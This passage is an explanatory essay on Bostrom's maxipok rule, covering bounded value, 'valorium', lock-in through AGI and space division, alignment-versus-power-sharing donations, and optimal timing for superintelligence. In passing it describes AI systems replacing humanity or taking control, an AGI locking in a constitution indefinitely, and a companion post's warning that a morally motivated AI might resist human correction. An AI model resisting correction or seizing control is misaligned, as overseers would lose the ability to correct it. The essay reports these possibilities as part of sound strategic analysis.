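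One way to capture this is to add up everyone's wellbeing, *W*, and apply a function that rises toward a ceiling, such as tanh(*W*). A world with *W* = 2 then has 96 percent of the maximum value, and doubling its total wellbeing adds less than four percentage points. If most surviving civilizations reached that level, they would be close to the ceiling. A limit on value also helps with the problem of tiny probabilities, since no outcome could be valuable enough to justify a serious sacrifice for a minute chance of achieving it.

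But the ceiling can't be so high that many futures fall well short of it, or so low that the world is already near it and a long future would add little. The view also makes the best action today depend on how well ancient societies and alien civilizations fared, because their wellbeing counts toward the total. And if the universe contains a great many aliens, humanity can change that total only slightly. The curve relating value to total wellbeing is almost straight over such a short stretch, so someone who accepted the ceiling would act much like someone who didn't, though with more concern for losses than for gains.

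Suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, which is a more damaging problem. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain. A decision-maker can leave it alone or use a technology that will either end it painlessly or make it ten times as large. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the gamble is worthwhile only when the chance of a painless end exceeds 90 percent. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10 percent, but that figure fits the chance of expansion.) On this view, the worst futures can keep getting worse, and nothing makes their values cluster near zero.

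This view may even imply that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that about 10^22 star systems are accessible. If one solar system could come close to the limit on goodness, a cosmos devoted to suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. A chance of that cosmos above one in 10^22 would then outweigh all the good that survival might bring, and extinction would be preferable, contrary to maxipok.

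Simon doubted that such futures are likely, because beings who preferred death could end their lives. He made an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten altruists. There are other exceptions, since animals can't choose to end their lives and whoever controls a digital mind might not allow it to.

### Resources put to their best use

Dichotomy could also be true if the best things are vastly better than everything else. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever yields the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the computer hardware that produces the most pleasure per joule. On this view, a future devoted to valorium is enormously good, and almost any other future has almost no value by comparison.

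In the exact version, efficient uses are those at least 90 percent as good, per unit of resources, as the most efficient use that our evidence makes likely. The claim is that other positive uses are, on average, less than a thousandth as good. Whether this is true depends on how future people are likely to use resources. The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't establish it, since almost no arrangement is a working car either, and people still make cars.

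The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure does too. Both patterns could be true. For example, holding a newborn child may be far better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

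MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between two ways of spending ten years. In one, every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life. In the other, you have three days of the best experience possible, and the rest is neutral. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option probably doesn't think the best possible experience is thousands of times better than the best they have known. But this preference may only reflect a lack of imagination, and humans did not evolve to reach the greatest possible wellbeing. They remain agnostic about whether the best possible experience is that much better.

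### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, different groups may control different parts of space, and only some of them may produce it. The value of the future would then depend on the share of space those groups control, which could be anything from zero to 100 percent. Individuals might also devote only part of their resources to producing valorium. The same objection applies to the argument from convergence, since some groups could stay outside the societies that converge, and to the argument from an upper limit if some groups create suffering.

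Suppose groups that make the best use of resources will hold 30 percent of them, and the other 70 percent will produce almost nothing of value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point then gains 0.3 percent of the best possible value, while raising those groups' share to 31 percent gains 1 percent if humanity survives. The example doesn't show which is easier to do, but maxipok gives no weight to the second option.

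Simon argued that this objection can instead support Maxipok. If space is divided among a vast number of groups, their differences may average out, so that nearly all surviving futures have a similar total value. People today should then concentrate on avoiding extinction before the division. He agreed that Dichotomy is less plausible with only a few groups. Averaging also works only if the groups' values are largely independent. If thousands of settlements inherit their values from a few founding powers, a change in those powers could shift the average across all the settlements.

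MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or how good the best uses of resources are. If you give some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of values, your overall distribution has plenty of probability at intermediate values.

They admit that this argument is too quick. If the best futures would be far more valuable in a world where Dichotomy holds, that possibility could dominate the calculation even at a modest credence. An upper limit on value doesn't support this objection, because a limit doesn't make the best futures better on any of the obvious ways of comparing moral theories. The valorium claim does raise the stakes on some of these comparisons. But if a theory on which the best uses are a thousand times better deserves extra weight for that reason, so does one on which they are a hundred thousand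 or ten billion times better. Unless credence falls as fast as the claimed value rises, the expected value grows without limit, and the theory that claims the most value always dominates the calculation.

### Maxipok against rival rules of thumb

Much of this argument may target a stronger claim than the rule requires. The forum commenter who called maxipok a heuristic that cannot be false, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, also complains in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that *Against Maxipok* recommends other priorities without showing that people who pursue them would do better than people who follow the rule. Showing that better actions exist is not enough, because people also need practical guidance for finding them. The world-government case is easy to judge only because it comes with exact numbers, and nobody choosing a real constitution will know that it makes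 all future civilization 5 percent worse.

Cotton-Barratt also offers a weaker form of Dichotomy. In this version, most lock-ins that would predictably affect the total value of the future would either leave the best outcomes open or restrict humanity to futures less than 10 percent as good. The restrictive ones would count as existential catastrophes, which people following maxipok would already try to avoid. Cotton-Barratt accepts that there are exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't. This version is more plausible than the original and may be enough for a rule of thumb. But even if most lock-ins are drastic, a few moderate ones could still matter more if people can influence them more easily.

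Another commenter defended maxipok as easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but agreeing on which values to make permanent would be much harder. Abandoning the rule could therefore encourage one group to impose its preferred future on everyone else. This argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for flawed realization, because governments would have to agree on which flaws are grave enough to count, and the rule has no clear threshold for that.

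### Empty futures and terrible ones

Maxipok also ignores differences among the futures that are not OK. A lifeless Earth and a galaxy full of tortured minds both count simply as failures. MacAskill and Assadi's formula has the same gap because it gives every catastrophe a value of zero. If *N* is the expected value of the future when humanity does not avoid catastrophe, the full gain from an action is

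(P_x − P_b)(K_b − N_b) + P_x(K_x − K_b) + (1 − P_x)(N_x − N_b).

Maxipok ignores the benefit of making a catastrophe less bad if one happens. Suppose an OK future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a future of vast suffering −5. One project shifts two percentage points of probability from extinction to an OK future, for a gain of 0.02. A second shifts one point from vast suffering to an OK future, for a gain of 0.06. Maxipok favors the first project because it raises the probability of an OK outcome more. A third project shifts one point from vast suffering to extinction, for a gain of 0.05, but maxipok assigns it no value because the probability of an OK outcome stays the same.

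In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom accepts that the simple concept of existential risk leaves out how good an OK future is. He writes that reducing the probability of negative-value outcomes is "obviously important", and that global values and coordination might also make the long-term outcome better or worse to varying degrees. How much these complications matter depends partly on unsettled questions about what makes one outcome better than another. He therefore suggests aiming for a civilization that could be trusted to answer such questions well where answers exist, and to find widely acceptable compromises where they don't.

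## What the rule recommends about work on AI

Applying maxipok to a career or a grant means estimating how much each option would change the probability of an OK outcome. A researcher considering a job should therefore subtract what the next-best applicant would have achieved in it, and a donor should subtract what others would have funded anyway. Both should also count side effects. For example, research that makes AI systems more reliable may also make them more profitable, and so intensify competition between the companies building them.

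Bostrom has pointed out that the rule does not favor direct methods over indirect ones. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI might do more by easing tension between rival governments than by studying AI systems. But indirect effects are harder to estimate, and maxipok provides no method for estimating them. People can persuade themselves that almost any work they already like reduces existential risk if they allow a long enough chain of causes.

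### Alignment research or the sharing of power

Suppose a donor can fund one of two large programs. The first does technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The second works on how people share power after advanced AI arrives, for example by designing rules that keep any one company or country from controlling the strongest systems. The numbers here are invented. Without either program, the probability of an OK outcome is 80 percent, and the expected value of an OK future is 0.5 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1.

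| | Alignment research | Sharing of power |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on the probability of OK (percentage points) | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Part that others would have achieved anyway | −0.6 | 0 |
| Indirect effects | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| **Net change in the probability of OK** | **+0.3** | **+0.2** |
| Expected value of an OK future | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| **Total gain in expected value** | **0.0015** | **0.0050** |

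Alignment research loses most of its direct effect because other donors already support it, and a little more because it speeds up competition. The work on power makes a permanent tyranny slightly less likely. It also gives rivals less reason to rush, because they can expect a share of the benefits. Maxipok favors alignment research because it raises the probability of an OK outcome by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the work on power.

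The ranking reverses once we count the value of surviving futures. By the impact formula in *Beyond Existential Risk*, alignment research gains 0.003 × 0.5 = 0.0015, while the work on power gains 0.002 × 0.5 + 0.802 × 0.005 = 0.0050. Most of the second figure comes from making OK futures slightly better. If the work on power raised their value from 0.5 to 0.5007, it would still gain more than alignment research. Nobody could measure an effect that small, though, and if Dichotomy is true, the effect would be negligible.

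Alignment research might also change the value of OK futures, for better or worse. If it mainly helps developers control their systems, it could help a would-be dictator as much as anyone else. In the example, if the value of OK futures fell from 0.5 to 0.498, the loss would outweigh the research's entire gain from reducing risk.

### A rule that counts only survival

One could defend a narrower focus by arguing that extinction is the only event with permanent effects. On this view, which MacAskill and Assadi call persistence skepticism, even world wars and global dictatorships eventually stop mattering. They point out that this view would justify maximizing the probability that human-originating civilization survives, a rule they call Max-PS, rather than maxipok.

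Max-PS would not lead to work on alignment, which Ord ranks as the highest priority in *The Precipice*. An AI that killed every human could build its own civilization, which would still have originated with humans. A persistence skeptic would also expect the AI's original goals to fade over time, like everything else.

Maxipok supports alignment work because a future run by AI with the wrong goals may be nearly worthless, however long it lasts. Bostrom's wealthy world without conscious beings is an example. But if the AI systems that replaced humanity had rich experiences and cared about good things, their future might count as OK even without humans. The case for alignment under maxipok is therefore strongest for people who doubt that an AI with unintended goals would create much of value.

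### How AI could make choices permanent

MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence skepticism. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and they describe two ways lock-in could happen.

People might use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to enforce a constitution or a set of laws. An AGI might also set up a lasting government of its own. Human rulers die and their successors reinterpret what they leave behind, but a digital agent can store exact copies of itself in many places and reload the original to check that its goals haven't changed. MacAskill and Assadi cite an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that an AGI could maintain a constitution indefinitely in this way.

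The other possible route is the division of space. Once groups can settle other star systems, each may be able to hold its territory against a much richer attacker, because the attacker would struggle to hit targets across light-years. Defenders could also surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wants. The first division of space might then last forever.

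Both mechanisms are speculative, and the second is weaker on its own. Secure borders would stop a group from being conquered, but its members could still change their minds about how to live. Their values would become permanent only if something inside the territory, such as an AI enforcing the founders' rules, prevented such changes. Even an AI with perfectly stable goals would have to decide how the rules apply to new circumstances, and its decisions could gradually change what the rules mean in practice.

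Earlier events could have permanent effects too, if they determine who is in charge when lock-in becomes possible. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a dictator secures power for ten years and uses that time to find ways of keeping it for twenty more. If AGI arrives within those twenty years, the dictator can use it to stay in power indefinitely.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi would therefore add several kinds of work to the usual efforts to reduce existential risk, including work on the rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the distribution of power in the institutions that control AGI. Some of this work would postpone permanent decisions. Treaties on digital rights or space resources could expire unless governments renewed them, and governments could temporarily ban anyone from settling or claiming territory in space. Other work would try to improve the decisions,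 for instance by using AI to help people think through moral arguments before committing. Their general principle is to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur".

Maxipok already covers part of this agenda, since a future with vast numbers of permanently miserable digital minds could count as a flawed realization. But someone following maxipok would give no weight to making an acceptable division of space somewhat fairer.

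MacAskill and Assadi call an event a "grand challenge" if the decisions surrounding it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent. In the donor example, that value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 without either program, so the threshold is a change of 0.0004. Changing the probability of an OK outcome by 0.08 percentage points would reach it, and so would raising the value of OK futures from 0.5 to 0.5005. A donor can use the threshold to help identify problems that maxipok would miss, but not to rank them. The donor still needs to know how much one more grant would achieve.

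### Aiming for good reflective governance

*Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes aiming for good reflective governance, a process that makes good decisions systematically, as well as avoiding existential catastrophe. A civilization has to get many decisions right to come close to the best possible future, and it is very unlikely to do so by chance. Great futures therefore probably come from such a process. A civilization with good reflective governance would try to pass on decision-making at least as good as its own, so this state could sustain itself, much as extinction does.

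The post warns against trying to set up such a system now, because nobody knows what it requires. Leaving out an ingredient could be disastrous if the world ended up under a thoughtful dictatorship that never discovered what was valuable. Extra ingredients are less worrying, since a good process could later discard most of them. For the next couple of decades, the post instead recommends encouraging truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, and researching what good reflective governance would involve. Cotton-Barratt made a similar point in 2025 in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, describing a sort of race to have a good process steering before a bad one.

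How far this departs from maxipok depends on which outcomes count as OK. The post assumes that merely fine futures have little value compared with great ones. If their value is so low that they count as dismally flawed, anyone following maxipok should already want good reflective governance, and the proposal would mainly give them a more concrete goal. If fine futures are OK, the proposal adds a goal that maxipok leaves out.

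A companion post, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, applies the idea to AI. It favors developing AI that can negotiate for people, help them identify wise actions, or act as a trustworthy witness without revealing confidential information. It gives personal assistants lower priority because, although they would help too, companies will probably build them anyway. More speculatively, it suggests giving AI systems some moral education in case they end up in control despite efforts to prevent it. The post acknowledges that this could backfire, since an AI with its own moral motives might have more reason to resist human correction.

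### How long to wait for advanced AI

People following maxipok need not delay advanced AI forever, even though delay loses little value from an impersonal perspective, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*. Other existential risks continue while they wait, and a permanent ban could lead to permanent stagnation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) mentions a model by Binder that weighs the background risk of waiting against the one-time risk of launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

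A simple version shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that launching superintelligence today causes an existential catastrophe, *g* the fraction by which safety work cuts that risk each year, and *h* the yearly existential risk from everything else. If the other risks end with a successful launch, the probability of an OK outcome after waiting *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^*t* × (1 − *p*(1 − *g*)^*t*).

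With invented values of 20 percent for *p*, 10 percent for *g* and 0.1 percent for *h*, the best wait is about 29 years, which raises the probability of an OK outcome from 80 to 96 percent. If *h* is 1 percent, the best wait is about eight years. Both results assume that everyone observes the delay and that safety work keeps succeeding at the same rate, which becomes harder to believe as the wait gets longer.

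### What is best for people alive today

Bostrom's own analysis takes a person-affecting perspective. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could give them medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, or about 0.07 percent. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence immediately has probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

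(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the 40 that people already have, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety work reduces the risk, although one in forty people dies each year of the wait. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

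| Yearly cut in AI risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, compared with 29 years in the impersonal example. The wait is shorter because the yearly rate of ordinary deaths, 2.5 percent, is 25 times the 0.1 percent yearly existential risk assumed in that example. Very slow safety progress also favors an early launch in most cases, since many people would die before the progress helped them much.

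Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is available now with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Safety work cuts that risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months and 25 percent a year for the following year, then more slowly. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly toward AGI and then be ready to pause before fully deploying it. He favors speed largely because 170,000 people die every day. Under maxipok, those deaths are almost no reason to hurry, so the case for speed would have to rest on its effect on existential risk.

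Bostrom does not retract maxipok in the paper. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, which he says might never get done, and writes that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Development might move to less cooperative countries or into military programs. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI once it ends. Enforcing a pause might require a control system that pushes the world toward totalitarianism, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. Someone applying maxipok would have to count these dangers, because each could change the probability of an OK outcome.

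In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position reckless. He complains that Bostrom can always answer critics by saying he only worked out what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they put off. This is a reasonable worry about how policymakers might use the paper, but it doesn't reveal a mistake in the model.

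Häggström's objection about preferences is more damaging. Bostrom mostly measures how long and how well people live, but many people alive today also care about what happens to humanity after them. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives and argues that it may roughly cancel out, since the young and the old care about each other, but this leaves out concern for people not yet born. Häggström guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, an analysis that respected existing people's preferences would tolerate far less risk.

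Häggström also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Maxipok doesn't require consent, but Bostrom treats it as a rule of thumb that leaves room for other moral ends, so someone could follow it and still accept Häggström's condition.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Whatever his reasons, the proposal is useful for comparing how the impersonal and person-affecting perspectives evaluate a short delay.

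Suppose a system with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe could be launched now or after a single 90-day delay. If other existential risks amount to 0.1 percent a year, maxipok favors the delay as long as it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.02 percentage points. To benefit people alive today, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.5 points, because about 0.6 percent of them would die during those 90 days at Bostrom's assumed death rate.

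If safety work reduces the risk by 1 percent a year, a 90-day wait lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points, which is enough to justify waiting under maxipok but not for the sake of existing people. At 10 percent a year, the wait lowers the risk by just over 0.5 points and is barely worthwhile for existing people too. At 70 percent a year, the rate Bostrom assumes just after AGI arrives, the wait lowers the risk by about 5 points and is clearly worthwhile from both perspectives.

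These figures leave out competition. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its own head start, because the pause ends once a rival catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, so even one 90-day wait could use up much of it, and repeated waits would use up more. If a law bound only some developers, less careful developers outside it might overtake them. With safety progress of 1 percent a year, an increase of 0.03 percentage points in the risk from those competitors would cancel the benefit of waiting under maxipok.
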